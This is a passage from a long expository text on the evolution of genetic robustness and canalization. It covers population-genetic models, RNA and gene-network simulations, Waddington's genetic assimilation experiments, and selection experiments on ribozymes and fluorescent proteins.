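| Mutation in one haploid gene | A duplicate copy | None |
| Mutation in one gene with two copies | A gene that makes the normal allele dominant | 0.001% |
| Mutation in 100 haploid genes with independent effects | A gene that masks mutations in all of them | About 0.1% |
| Immigrants make up 1% of each generation and bring unsuitable alleles | A gene that masks the immigrant alleles | About 1% |
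| One individual in ten meets a condition that lowers fitness by 10% | A mechanism that keeps development normal in that condition | About 1% |

A buffer against mutation therefore has to protect many genes at once. Proulx and Phillips give the example of heat-shock proteins, which include Hsp90. If one protected about 100 genes, its 0.1% advantage could outweigh drift even in a population of about 2,000, assuming it masked every harmful mutation completely. A less effective protein would need a larger population.

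The way the genes interact makes surprisingly little difference. A pathway that fails when any one gene fails can have up to about 2.7 times the load of a set of independent genes, but Proulx and Phillips found this excess only over a narrow range of fitness losses in their numerical calculations. In a network that needs only one working gene, so little load remains that selection hardly favours further protection.

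Stronger stabilizing selection might seem to make a buffer more valuable. Wagner, Booth and Bagheri-Chaichian (1997), in *A population genetic theory of canalization*, analysed the case in which mutation and selection are in balance. The advantage of a buffering allele is

s = kCV,

where k is again the strength of stabilizing selection, V is the genetic variance, and C is the proportion of the variance that the allele suppresses. But stronger selection also removes variation. With n loci that each contribute 2u/k, V is 2nu/k, so

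s = 2Cnu.

The strength of selection cancels out. Hermisson and Wagner call this a catch-22, because stabilizing selection eliminates the variation that would make a buffer useful. They conclude that a buffer's advantage is very small when the mutation rate is below one in 10,000 per locus.

This calculation also favors buffering, because it assumes that one change can reduce the effects of all the genes without moving the trait from its optimum. Hermisson and colleagues later dropped that assumption. In their model, populations often settled in states that were rather sensitive to mutation, and only genes with high mutation rates became well buffered.

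Migration can favor canalization more strongly than mutation does because it supplies unsuitable alleles much faster. Immigrants also tend to bring the same alleles generation after generation, so a gene that masks those alleles may evolve more easily than one that masks arbitrary mutations. Proulx and Phillips suggest that migration may explain much genetic canalization, with protection against new mutations as a by-product.

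### Protection against the environment, with genetic protection as a by-product

The catch-22 does not apply to environmental disturbances. Selection can remove an allele that makes wings too short, but it cannot remove cold weather or random errors in development. These produce new variation in every generation, however strong selection was in the last one.

Suppose a wing 1 mm longer or shorter than the best length lowers fitness by 1%, so k is 0.01 per mm², and environmental differences cause a variance of 1 mm². A mechanism that suppresses a tenth of this variance has a fitness advantage of 0.1%. One that suppresses a tenth of the genetic variance from 100 loci, each with a mutation rate of one in 100,000, has an advantage of 0.02%. If stabilizing selection becomes twice as strong, the first advantage doubles to 0.2%, but the second is still 0.02% once the population reaches its new balance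 between mutation and selection.

Selection should therefore build environmental canalization fairly easily. Hermisson and Wagner find it puzzling that most traits still vary so much with the environment, and they infer that some unidentified mechanism limits how strongly traits can be canalized against it.

The same mechanism might also protect against mutations. In *A single mode of canalization*, Meiklejohn and Hartl (2002) conclude that evolution should produce a single kind of buffering against every sort of disturbance. If so, genetic robustness could evolve even though mutations are too rare to select for it directly.

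Adult insect size illustrates how this could work. Cold slows a larva's growth, so if the larva always pupated at the same age, the adult would be small. Proulx and Phillips explain that an insect can keep its adult size constant by changing when it pupates. A larva that delayed pupation until it reached a certain size would compensate for slow growth whether cold or an allele caused it.

Such a correction has limits. Feedback can compensate for an enzyme that works too slowly, but not for a mutation that removes an essential part of the system, including the feedback itself. Protection against one kind of disturbance also does not guarantee protection against another. In yeast, Richardson and colleagues found that deleting the gene *HTZ1* made genetically identical cells more variable in shape but did not, overall, increase the effects of new mutations. Meiklejohn and Hartl's single mode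 is therefore not a general rule, though it may hold for particular mechanisms.

### The dispute over dominance

Geneticists had argued about the strength of selection for buffering long before these models. An allele is dominant if one copy has nearly the same effect as two, and recessive if one copy has little effect. Most harmful mutations are recessive to the normal allele, so an individual with one normal and one defective copy is usually healthy. In 1928 Ronald Fisher proposed that selection had caused this by favouring modifiers, genes elsewhere in the genome that make carriers of one defective copy more like normal individuals.

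Sewall Wright replied that selection on a modifier would be only about as strong as the mutation rate. Proulx and Phillips reach the same limit by their own method. With a mutation rate of one in 100,000, selection on the modifier would outweigh drift only in populations with an effective size above about 50,000. A side effect that reduced fitness by even one part in 10,000 would be ten times as large as the modifier's benefit. Fisher accepted that the selection was about this weak but denied that this settled the question. He and Wright exchanged hostile papers in 1934 and never corresponded again, according to the University of British Columbia's *The Debate over Dominance*.

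Wright thought that dominance followed from the way enzymes work. Henrik Kacser and James Burns developed this explanation in 1981 with a model of metabolic pathways. In a simple version, ten enzymes act in sequence and each offers equal resistance to the flow. Removing one enzyme stops the flow. Halving its activity doubles its resistance and raises the total from ten units to eleven, so the flow falls by only 9%. A heterozygote with half the normal activity therefore has nearly normal flow, which makes the normal allele almost completely dominant.

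Wright's explanation is now more widely accepted, though Hermisson and Wagner think the case against Fisher may be less straightforward than most biologists assume. Biologists learned from the dispute that a trait can be robust without selection for robustness, and that mutation at a single locus gives a modifier very little advantage. They did not learn whether selection can favour a buffer that protects hundreds of genes, or one that also protects against migration or bad weather, because Fisher and Wright considered recurrent mutation at one locus.

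### Telling a buffer from the generic effect

Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by measuring the effects of new mutations that selection has not yet filtered. If a buffer fails in a new environment, new mutations should have larger effects there than in the usual one. If the new environment only changes which mutations have large effects, new mutations should produce about as much variation in the trait in both environments, even though the variation already in the population has increased. Suitable mutations come from mutation accumulation lines, which researchers breed from very few individuals each generation so that most mutations escape selection.

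A weaker test is to move populations both ways between cool and hot environments. Reshuffling should release variation both when a cool-adapted population moves into heat and when a population that has long lived in heat moves into the cool. If the cause is instead a buffer that fails only in heat, variation should rise only in the first case. But a population that has spent many generations in heat may have evolved its own buffer, so a rise in both directions would not rule out buffering.

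Even a clear difference in the effects of new mutations would not show that the protection evolved because it reduces those effects. Many heat-shock proteins are vital to the cell under ordinary conditions, and selection may have favoured them for that reason. To establish canalization, researchers would need to compare the present genotype with its ancestors, or with alternative genotypes that produce the same trait and are at least as fit. Santiago Elena and Richard Lenski measured the effects of new mutations in an ancestral strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and in a descendant that had evolved in the laboratory. They found no evidence that the descendant had become more robust.

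## Computer models of RNA and gene networks: neutral networks, robustness and evolvability

The models described so far assign each allele an effect. In models of RNA and gene networks, a computer calculates the phenotype from the whole genotype, so the effect of one mutation depends on the other mutations already present. In some of these models, robustness hides genetic differences and also helps a population evolve new traits.

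### RNA folding and neutral networks

RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, A, C, G and U. The chain folds back on itself where units pair up, mainly C with G and A with U. Many RNA molecules work only with a particular pattern of pairs, called a fold. Computer programs can predict the fold from the sequence, so researchers can treat the sequence as the genotype and the fold as the phenotype.

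RNA has far more possible sequences than folds. A chain of 12 units has about 16.8 million possible sequences. Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic correlations greatly increase mutational robustness*, found only 57 folds among them, although 85% of the sequences did not fold. For chains of 20 units, *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts* reports about 1.1 trillion sequences and 11,218 folds, with 95% of the sequences sharing a tenth of the folds.

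A neutral network is a set of genotypes with the same phenotype, connected by single mutations. The table shows one in an imaginary molecule with three units, each either 0 or 1. The molecule has eight possible sequences and five folds, named here by colour. Every sequence has three neighbours, each one mutation away.

| Sequence | Fold | Neighbours | Robustness | New folds within one mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
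| 000 | red | 001 red, 010 blue, 100 green | 1/3 | 2 |
| 001 | red | 000 red, 011 red, 101 yellow | 2/3 | 1 |
| 011 | red | 001 red, 010 blue, 111 black | 1/3 | 2 |
| 010 | blue | 110 blue, 000 red, 011 red | 1/3 | 1 |
| 110 | blue | 010 blue, 100 green, 111 black | 1/3 | 2 |
| 100 | green | 000 red, 101 yellow, 110 blue | 0 | 3 |
| 101 | yellow | 001 red, 100 green, 111 black | 0 | 3 |
| 111 | black | 011 red, 101 yellow, 110 blue | 0 | 3 |

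The robustness of a sequence is the share of its neighbours that have the same fold. For 000 this is one in three, because only 001 also has the red fold. Its other two neighbours have new folds, one blue and one green.

The three red sequences form a neutral network, since single mutations lead from 000 to 001 and on to 011 without changing the fold. In a population of only 000, no single mutation can produce yellow or black. If the population drifts to 001, a single mutation can produce yellow, and if it drifts on to 011, a single mutation can produce black. Selection neither helps nor hinders this drift as long as red is the best fold.

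RNA sequences with the same fold form larger connected networks than they would if folds were assigned to sequences at random. Greenbury and colleagues compared RNA with a random map that kept the same number of sequences for each fold. Robustness in RNA could be many orders of magnitude higher than in the random map, where sequences with the same fold were often too scattered to form large neutral networks. However, neighbouring RNA sequences also tend to have similar sets of folds within reach of a mutation, so a drifting population finds new folds more slowly than it would if each step led to an independent set.

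Some folds have several separate neutral networks, because changing a C–G pair into a G–C pair takes two mutations and the first one breaks the pair. By this reasoning, a fold with three pairs in a row has about eight networks, and a population cannot drift from one to another by single neutral mutations.

### The robustness–evolvability paradox

Evolvability is a population's capacity to produce heritable variation that selection can turn into adaptation. Robustness seems to reduce it, because a robust organism's mutations seldom change the phenotype. But robustness also lets neutral genetic differences build up, and these may allow further mutations to produce new phenotypes.

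In *Robustness and evolvability* (2008), Andreas Wagner (not the Wagner who worked with Hermisson) resolved this paradox by separating the robustness of a genotype from that of a phenotype. Genotype robustness is the share of a sequence's neighbours with the same fold, and phenotype robustness is the average of this share over all sequences with that fold. Wagner measured evolvability as the number of different new folds within one mutation of either a single sequence or the whole set of sequences with a given fold.

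In the toy molecule, greater robustness goes with access to fewer new folds when sequences are compared, but more when folds are compared. The most robust sequence, 001, has one new fold one mutation away, while the three sequences with no robustness have three each. Red is the most robust fold, with an average robustness of 4/9, compared with 1/3 for blue and zero for the others. The red network borders on all four other folds, while every other fold borders on only three.

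Wagner found the same pattern in chains of 30 units. More robust sequences had fewer new folds around them (rank correlation −0.64 across 75,000 sequences), while more robust folds had more new folds around them (correlation 0.55 across 25,000 folds). The networks were too large to examine completely, so Wagner sampled 100 sequences for each fold, counted the new folds around them and multiplied the count by how common the fold was. Common folds are also more robust, so this method of estimation accounts for part of the second correlation.

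His simulations avoid this problem. He started each population with 500 copies of one sequence, mutated every copy once per generation, and replaced any that lost the original fold with copies of the survivors. After ten generations, populations with a common, robust fold had an average of 2,118 new folds within one mutation, compared with 874 for populations with a rare, less robust fold. Fewer mutants died in populations with the common fold, so these populations accumulated more diverse sequences. Across 4,000 folds the advantage was more modest, with a correlation of 0.27 between how common a fold was and how many new folds its population could reach.

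Robustness can also increase during such a process. In large populations with frequent mutation, sequences gather over time in the more robust parts of the neutral network, whereas small populations with rare mutation wander over the whole network. The more robust parts loosely resemble the flat regions that training can reach in neural networks.

A sequence can have many new folds nearby without having a useful one nearby. Wagner also measured how many mutations a random walk needed to reach a fold chosen in advance. The number barely depended on the robustness of the starting sequence (a correlation of 0.01) or of the starting fold. Walks took longer when the target was rare. The median walk passed through 63 different folds, so the properties of the first one had little influence on the rest of the walk.

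A large neutral network does not increase evolvability if mutations lead from all its members to the same phenotypes. *Degeneracy* (Whitacre 2009) describes earlier simulations in which artificially adding neutral mutations had little effect on evolvability. In Whitacre's own simulations, systems with exact duplicates of proteins were robust but could reach few new phenotypes. When the proteins' functions overlapped only partly, the systems were both robust and evolvable.

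In all these models, hidden differences between genotypes with the same phenotype appear only after a further mutation. The results therefore support the idea that neutral diversity helps later mutations produce new phenotypes. This is a different claim from saying that a new environment reveals the differences directly.

### When robustness speeds adaptation

In *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010) worked out when the benefit of neutral diversity outweighs the loss of new phenotypes. In their model, robustness is q, the fraction of mutations that are neutral. The other mutations change the phenotype to one of the K alternatives that the genotype can reach, out of P in total. Each neutral mutation gives the genotype a new random set of K alternatives. All the alternatives are lethal until the environment changes and one of them becomes the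 best phenotype. The model gives the average time until a mutation produces that phenotype.

Suppose first that K equals P, so that every individual can produce the new phenotype. A population of 10,000 with one mutation per 1,000 births has about ten new mutants per generation. If there are 100 alternatives, the chance that a mutant has the right one is (1 − q)/100, and the average wait is about

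10/(1 − q) generations.

Adaptation here takes 10 generations with no robustness, 20 if half of mutations are neutral and 100 if nine in ten are, so robustness only slows it.

Suppose that K is 5. Only individuals whose set of five includes the new phenotype can produce it. On average they make up 5% of the population at any level of robustness, but robustness affects how they are spread among populations. If q is close to zero, nearly all individuals in a population have the same genotype, and there is a 95% chance that this genotype cannot produce the new phenotype. In that case, the population cannot produce it until a rare neutral mutation supplies a suitable genotype. With more robustness, the population contains many genotypes, and some of them are probably suitable. With q close to 1, it contains even more genotypes, but they hardly ever produce a new phenotype.

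Adaptation is therefore fastest at an intermediate level of robustness, and this level rises as K shrinks relative to P. Draghi and colleagues estimated that K was about 19 and P more than 60,000 in simulated RNA chains of 40 units. A neutral mutation replaced about 30% of the accessible folds, not all of them as the simple model assumes, but evolvability still peaked at intermediate robustness.

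Robustness speeds up adaptation less when populations are larger or mutation rates are higher, presumably because such populations are already diverse. In a comparison between one robust strain and one fragile strain, either could therefore adapt faster, which makes the selection experiments on ribozymes and fluorescent proteins harder to interpret.

### Simulated gene networks

Some genes make proteins that switch other genes on or off. In the 1990s Andreas Wagner introduced what became a standard simulation of such networks. Each gene is a node that is either on (+1) or off (−1). A matrix lists the interactions, where w_ij is the effect of gene j on gene i, positive if it activates the gene and negative if it represses it. Starting from a fixed pattern, the computer repeatedly updates every gene by the rule

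new state of gene i = sign of (w_i1 S_1 + w_i2 S_2 + … + w_in S_n),

where S_j is the present state of gene j. If the pattern stops changing, it is the phenotype. Networks that never settle die or have very low fitness. The others leave more offspring the closer their final pattern is to a target. Offspring inherit the matrix with occasional mutations, and in sexual versions they receive some rows from each parent.

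A network of two genes shows how this produces hidden variation. Gene 1 activates itself with strength 2 and represses gene 2 with strength 1. Gene 2 represses gene 1 with strength 1 and activates itself with strength 0.5. Both genes start on, so gene 1 receives a net input of 2 − 1 = 1 and stays on, while gene 2 receives −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and switches off. The pattern then stays the same.

If a mutation strengthens the repression of gene 1 from 1 to 1.9, gene 1 still receives a net input of 0.1 and the phenotype is unchanged. If a second change weakens gene 1's activation of itself from 2 to 1.5, the original network still settles in the same pattern, but in the mutant gene 1 now receives −0.4. Both genes switch off, then both switch on again, and the network never settles.

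Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner (2007), in *Innovation and robustness in complex regulatory gene networks*, found that gene networks with the same phenotype form large neutral networks, as RNA sequences do. On a scale from 0 (identical wiring) to 1 (completely different), randomly chosen pairs with the same phenotype differed by more than 0.8 on average. A population can therefore change nearly all its wiring, one interaction at a time, while keeping its phenotype. It may have to drift far to reach new phenotypes, because most appeared only at a distance of about 0.5 from any one network. Among 3,000 networks, the more robust ones had fewer new phenotypes nearby (a correlation of −0.55), as was also found for single RNA sequences.

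In 2003 Aviv Bergman and Mark Siegal used simulations of this kind to study whether hidden variation requires a special capacitor such as Hsp90. They let populations of networks evolve and then disabled single genes. Disabling most genes, and perhaps any gene, released variation, which supports Hermisson and Wagner's point that released variation is not evidence of a dedicated buffer. Populations in which such knockouts could arise by mutation also adapted faster to a new target.

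Iwasaki, Tsuda and Kawata (2013), in *Genetic and environmental factors affecting cryptic variations in gene regulatory networks*, tested new environments directly. They simulated asexual populations of 100,000 individuals with 20 genes each, four of which determined the phenotype. Each environment had its own signal to the network and its own best phenotype, and each individual experienced all the usual environments during its life. After 20,000 generations of stabilizing selection, they exposed the population to a new signal. They divided the range of possible phenotypes into cells and counted how many the population occupied. It occupied more cells than in a usual environment, and they took the difference as the amount of hidden variation.

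Hidden variation fell by about 4.5 cells for each usual environment added, from one to six. Individuals that met more environments probably used more of the network, which left fewer places for neutral mutations. The same populations evolved larger and denser networks, which could have increased hidden variation, but it still fell overall. Stronger stabilizing selection reduced the visible variation without significantly changing the hidden variation. These figures are counts of phenotypes, not measurements of additive genetic variance.

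### Canalizing rules in Boolean networks

A Boolean network also treats genes as on or off, but each gene can have its own logical rule. The biologist Stuart Kauffman called a rule canalizing if one input, at one of its two values, fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. For example, a gene might switch on if input 1 is on, or if inputs 2 and 3 are both on. When input 1 is on, the gene is on whatever the other two are. When input 1 is off, the gene is off if either of the others is off. A rule is nested canalizing if its inputs can be put in an order where each one can fix the output when the earlier ones have not.

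Such rules dampen disturbances. Across the eight possible combinations of inputs, switching input 1 changes the output in six cases, and switching input 2 or input 3 changes it in two cases for each. A random switch therefore has a 42% chance of changing the output. If the gene were instead on when an odd number of inputs were on, every switch would change the output.

Kadelka (2025), in *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks*, reports that canalizing rules make up nearly all the rules in 122 expert-built models of real gene networks. About 5% of all possible rules with four inputs are canalizing, and about 0.03% of those with five. Modellers may have inflated this contrast. Kadelka notes that some assume nested canalizing rules when they reconstruct a network from limited data, and that researchers may be more likely to publish models with interesting properties.

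Despite the name, a canalizing rule is not evidence of canalization in Waddington's sense. Kadelka lists selection for stable phenotypes as one possible origin of these rules, alongside selection for evolvability and the ordinary chemistry of gene regulation. For example, proteins that bind to DNA cooperatively naturally produce such rules.

### Noise and the trade-off with adaptability

Genetically identical cells differ because the chemical reactions inside them are partly random. Estrella Dzib and Holehouse (2026), in *How is gene-regulatory evolution affected by cell-to-cell variability?*, added this noise to Wagner's gene-network simulation. They multiplied each interaction by a random factor averaging 1, drawn anew for each individual. The target pattern of gene activity stayed fixed. In populations that evolved with more noise, more of the interactions pushed genes towards that pattern,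 and mutations generally disturbed the phenotype less.

This is an example of how protection against mutation can evolve as a by-product of protection against other disturbances. But noise and mutation both alter the entries of the same matrix in this model, so it is not surprising that the two kinds of protection overlap. In real organisms, noise and mutations may act at different points.

Protection against noise may also slow adaptation. In *Global geometry of the genotype—phenotype map*, Ikeda, Kaneko and Hatakeyama (2026) examined all 32,768 genotypes in a model with six on–off elements. Each genotype could produce several phenotypes, with different probabilities. Genotypes that reliably produced one phenotype tended to lie deep inside the region of high fitness, where most of their mutants were also fit. Less reliable genotypes tended to lie near the edge, fewer mutations away from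 genotypes that suited a different environment.

Ikeda and colleagues then simulated evolution in an environment that alternated between two targets. The more often the environment switched, the more often populations ended up near the edge, where development was less reliable but the other target was quicker to reach. In a constant environment with strong noise, populations moved towards the interior.

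They explain the apparent conflict with work on neutral networks by proposing that noise changes which genotypes are neutral. When noise is weak, all genotypes that usually produce the right phenotype are about equally fit, so a population can drift among them and reach the edge. Strong noise makes the more reliable genotypes fitter, so selection keeps the population away from the edge.

### What the models leave out

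Robustness has no fitness penalty in most of these models. Draghi and colleagues could set q to any value, and the extra interactions in Iwasaki and colleagues' networks did not reduce fitness. Real cells, however, need energy and materials to maintain a backup pathway or a chaperone. When the advantage of robustness is small, as in the dispute over dominance, even a slight fitness penalty could outweigh it.

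These simulations also use single populations without migration. In nature, separate populations might drift to different parts of a neutral network, giving the species as a whole access to many new phenotypes but each local population access to few. Migration would then affect how quickly a useful genotype spread.

The models also simplify environmental change. The target typically jumps to a new phenotype at once or alternates between two, whereas a changing climate can shift the best values of many traits gradually. Population size usually stays constant, so a simulated population can persist for thousands of generations until the right mutation appears, but a real one might die out first.

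Most of the models also represent a single molecule or the state of a single cell. Jiang, Kreitman and Reinitz (2023), in *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms*, simulated organisms in which the same genes control many cell types, so a mutation that improves one cell type can damage others. Evolvability peaked at a robustness of about 0.99, compared with about 0.5 in a classical neutral-network model. The peak was higher because, at lower robustness, damage to other cell types made helpful mutations less likely to spread.

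## Selection experiments: whether revealed variation speeds adaptation

In computer models, hidden variation can help a population reach new phenotypes. Researchers have tested this in real populations by exposing flies, caterpillars and molecules to new conditions and then selecting among the variants that appeared. The insect experiments show that selection can act on the variation that an unusual environment reveals. To find out whether this variation speeds adaptation, researchers also need a comparable population without it, which is much easier to produce with molecules.

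### Waddington's heat-shock experiment

A fruit fly's wing has long veins joined by short crossveins. Waddington began with a stock of wild flies from Edinburgh that never had a broken posterior crossvein under normal conditions. He heated pupae to 40°C for four hours when they were 17 to 23 hours old. Of the 2,213 flies he scored, 747 (34%) had a gap in this crossvein or lacked it entirely. Biologists call such flies phenocopies because the environment has given them a trait that resembles the effect of a known mutation.

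He then set up two lines and heated the pupae of both in every generation. In one he bred only from flies with the defect, and in the other only from flies with normal wings.

| Generation | Defective after heat, line selected for the defect | Defective after heat, line selected for normal wings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 18% |
| 5 | 62% | 34% |
| 14 | 79% | 8% |
| 16 | 85% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 23% |
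| 23 | 97% | 14% |

Most of the jump at generation 5 probably came from better timing of the heat treatment rather than from selection. Waddington had found that heat worked best on pupae aged 21 to 23 hours, and from then on he treated only those, which raised the response in both lines. Better timing cannot explain why the lines then diverged further. He had no explanation for the later rise in the line selected for normal wings.

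In every generation he also raised some unheated flies from the line selected for the defect. All had normal veins until generation 14, when a few showed the defect, rising to 1–2% by generation 16. Further breeding produced four lines in which 67% to 95% of flies had the defect at a constant 25°C. This is genetic assimilation, in which selection turns a trait first produced by an environmental stimulus into one that appears without it. Although heat had first produced the defect, it was even more common at 18°C, appearing in at least 99% of flies.

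Crosses showed that genes on several chromosomes contributed to the trait. The X chromosome had a large effect, but not simply because it carries the known *crossveinless* gene. Waddington thought new mutations were an unlikely cause, because several would have had to spread through a large population within a few generations.

### A threshold model of genetic assimilation

A model like Rendel's, but with a threshold in place of the curve, can reproduce this result. The vein breaks if a fly's underlying score, such as the amount of some substance in the developing wing, exceeds the threshold. *Evolution of genetic assimilation* describes a version in which a heat shock lowers the threshold and selection raises the average score.

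Suppose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 3.5 under normal conditions and 0.4 after heat. The table gives the share of flies with the defect as selection raises the mean.

| Mean score | Defective after heat | Defective without heat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 0.02% |
| 1.4 | 84% | 1.8% |
| 2.4 | 98% | 14% |
| 5 | nearly all | 93% |

The second row is close to Waddington's generation 16. At the start, only about one untreated fly in 4,300 has the defect, so without heat an experimenter would have almost nothing to select. Heat produces the defect in a third of the flies, those with the highest scores. Their offspring inherit some of the alleles that raise the score. Once enough of these alleles have accumulated, many flies exceed even the normal threshold.

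The alleles have the same effect on the score throughout, and no buffer fails. Genetic assimilation, like other releases of hidden variation, is therefore not by itself evidence of canalization. The same caution applies to traits that experimenters selected in flies with impaired Hsp90.

Waddington had proposed a more elaborate account, in which selection also stabilizes the new form of development until it too is canalized. He suggested that one set of genes might do this while a separate genetic switch replaced the heat, but his crosses gave little evidence of such a division. He later accepted the threshold account as a simplified version of what he had meant.

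### Ether and four-winged flies

In another experiment, Waddington exposed fly embryos to ether vapour. Some developed enlarged, wing-like halteres, and he bred from these flies in each generation. According to *Inheritance of Acquired Traits in Insects and Other Animals*, untreated flies with wing-like halteres appeared after fewer than 30 generations.

Geneticists repeated the ether treatment in 1996 and traced part of the response to *Ultrabithorax*, the gene that makes halteres develop differently from wings. They exposed three-hour-old embryos to ether for ten minutes, and eight generations of selection raised the share of flies with altered halteres from 13% to 45%. The frequency of one *Ultrabithorax* variant rose from 39% to 87%, but fell to 11% in a line selected for resistance to ether. Variants in three genes elsewhere in the genome hardly changed in frequency, so either the *Ultrabithorax*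 variant or one very close to it affected how flies responded to ether. The *Ultrabithorax* variant was already common in the original stock, where untreated flies had normal halteres.

None of these flies was adapting to heat or ether. The experimenters chose which abnormality to favour, and Waddington saw no reason to think that a broken crossvein helps a fly in the heat. He expected that selecting another of the wing deformities produced by heat would have given similar results. Nanjundiah (2010), in *C H Waddington, Canalisation and Genetic Assimilation*, adds that many of the treated flies died, that many survivors were abnormal and weak, and that the four-winged flies could not fly. Natural selection would have eliminated most of them. The experiments show that severe stress can reveal heritable variation, but they do not measure how often that variation is useful.

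### Standing variation or new mutations

Two experimental designs tested whether heat or ether had revealed existing alleles, or had instead caused new mutations or some other inherited change.

K. G. Bateman repeated some of Waddington's experiments with ordinary outbred flies and with isogenic flies, which are nearly identical genetically. According to *bric à brac (bab), a central player in the gene regulatory network*, genetic assimilation worked only in the outbred stocks. This suggests that selection used standing variation, since the isogenic flies had almost none. If heat itself had produced the necessary changes, it should have done so in the isogenic flies too. The result doesn't rule out new mutations, because a rare one might not have occurred in the isogenic stocks.

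The other design, which Nanjundiah describes, kept the breeding flies away from the stimulus. Waddington treated some members of each family, identified the families that responded most strongly, and bred from the untreated siblings in those families. Cattle breeders use the same method when they choose a bull because his sisters give a lot of milk. The trait still came to appear without the stimulus, although none of the flies' ancestors had been exposed to it. Mutations caused by heat or ether could not have contributed, because the treated flies left no descendants in the line.

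New mutations sometimes played a part when the breeding flies were treated. In a selection experiment on stunted, "dumpy" wings, a mutation of large effect seems to have arisen during the experiment, possibly because of the heat. According to the blog Genes to Genomes, a 2017 study by Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues repeated the heat-shock procedure and used DNA sequencing to study four abnormal traits. It found that new mutations, including small deletions and insertions of mobile stretches of DNA, can also drive the process.

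The most recent repeat favours standing variation. Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, studied flies with extra pieces of wing vein. The trait became independent of the stimulus in both outbred and inbred populations. The main cause was selection on existing alleles that affect gene regulation, not changes induced by stress. The result in inbred flies need not contradict Bateman's, since inbred populations can retain some genetic differences. New mutations may matter in particular cases, but they are not needed to explain Waddington's results.

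### A hidden colour response in hornworms

Selection can also strengthen a trait's response to the environment instead of making the trait independent of it. In 2006 Yuichiro Suzuki and Frederik Nijhout showed this in the tobacco hornworm, a normally green caterpillar. A mutation that lowers its level of juvenile hormone, which affects skin colour, turns it black. Heat shock did not visibly change the colour of normal caterpillars, but it turned some black mutants partly green.

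Suzuki and Nijhout bred one line from the mutants that turned greenest after heat and another from those that changed least. After 13 generations, heat turned caterpillars in the first line green but left those in the second black. Hormone levels had evolved along with the colour response. The variation had been hidden because normal caterpillars have so much hormone that small differences in it do not affect their colour. The mutation brought the level close to the threshold where they do.

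Revealing this variation took both heat and the mutation, so the original population would not have shown it in a hot summer. The outcome is still more plausible as an adaptation than a four-winged fly, because a related hornworm is naturally dark in cool conditions, when dark skin absorbs more warmth, and green in warm ones. But the experimenters again chose the direction of selection, and they did not compare the speed of evolution with that in a population lacking the hidden variation.

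### Ribozymes with and without hidden variation

A ribozyme is an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction. In *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011) used a ribozyme from the bacterium *Azoarcus* that cuts another RNA molecule and attaches part of it to its own end. They could select for this activity by copying only the ribozymes that had acquired that part.

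The experimenters first let hidden variation build up in two populations of RNA molecules, lines A and B. For ten generations, they introduced about one new mutation per molecule in each generation and kept only the molecules that could still carry out their usual reaction. Line B was also exposed to formamide, a chemical that destabilizes RNA. By the last generation, more than 99% of the sampled molecules carried mutations, but neither population's activity differed significantly from its activity in the first generation.

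The researchers then replaced an oxygen atom with sulphur at the cutting site of the substrate, the RNA that the ribozyme has to cut. They took about ten trillion molecules from each line and a similar number from the original population as a control. All three populations evolved under the same conditions for eight generations, with a much lower mutation rate than before.

By generation 5, activity on the new substrate had risen by an average of 19.5% per generation in the population from line A, 15.5% in the one from line B and 2.5% in the control. The populations with hidden variation therefore adapted about eight and six times as fast as the control. Hayden and colleagues calculated these ratios when the gap was widest, and it narrowed afterwards. There was also only one control population, so the experiment does not measure how much its speed would have varied by chance. The control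 also contained some variation, because the researchers had made the original population with the same error-prone copying, which left about one mutation per molecule.

Sequencing showed that a genotype with four particular mutations made up 23% of molecules in the population from line B by generation 8. It reacted with the new substrate more than twice as fast as the original ribozyme. Hayden and colleagues did not find the full combination in lines A or B before the substrate changed, but many molecules in line B already had two or three of the four mutations as hidden variation. In the control, hardly any molecules had two at the start and none in the sample had three. The genotype reached only 0.2% there.

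This head start matters because selection takes time to make a rare genotype common. Hayden and colleagues estimated that the genotype reproduced 1.82 times as well as the rest of the population. At that rate, its share can rise from 0.5% to about 25% in seven generations. If it started at 0.001%, it would reach only 0.07% in the same time.

None of the four mutations improved activity on the original substrate. One reduced it by 33%. The other three had no statistically significant effect, although average activity was 17% lower with one and 28% lower with another in a small number of measurements. Some of the "hidden" mutations may therefore have been slightly harmful and survived because selection was too weak to remove them.

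Line A is harder to interpret. Its most successful genotype, which made up 31% of the final population, could not react with the new substrate on its own and became active only when mixed with working ribozymes. The eightfold figure therefore partly reflects cooperation between molecules.

### Fluorescent proteins in living bacteria

In 2019 Jia Zheng, Joshua Payne and Andreas Wagner ran a similar test with more replication, using a yellow fluorescent protein. According to Lee and Marx's *Tales from the crypt(ic)*, the team mutated the protein's gene and put the variants into *Escherichia coli* cells. A sorting machine kept the 20% of cells whose yellow fluorescence was closest to the original. Four replicate populations went through four rounds of mutation and sorting, so mutations accumulated while the colour stayed much the same.

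The researchers then selected for green fluorescence, which the original protein has only weakly. In each of four rounds they kept only the greenest cells, at most one in a thousand. Control populations had not accumulated mutations before this stage.

The populations with hidden variation became green faster. They gained most of their advantage in the first round, after which both groups improved at roughly similar rates. The difference between them remained after four rounds.

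Hidden variation also changed which proteins could evolve. Suppose three mutations together make the protein bright green, but any one of them alone makes it less green. Direct selection for green would eliminate each mutation before the others arose. If two of them do not affect yellow fluorescence, they can accumulate during selection for yellow, and the third can complete the combination after selection switches to green.

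Zheng, Payne and Wagner reconstructed the intermediate proteins to trace the routes by which populations evolved green fluorescence. In the control populations, almost every mutation along the way was beneficial in any order, and the populations ended up with very similar genotypes. In the populations with hidden variation, nearly every route included a mutation that would have been harmful under selection for green, and the populations ended up more different from one another. The accumulated variants were therefore useful mainly because they made later mutations beneficial, as in neutral-network models.

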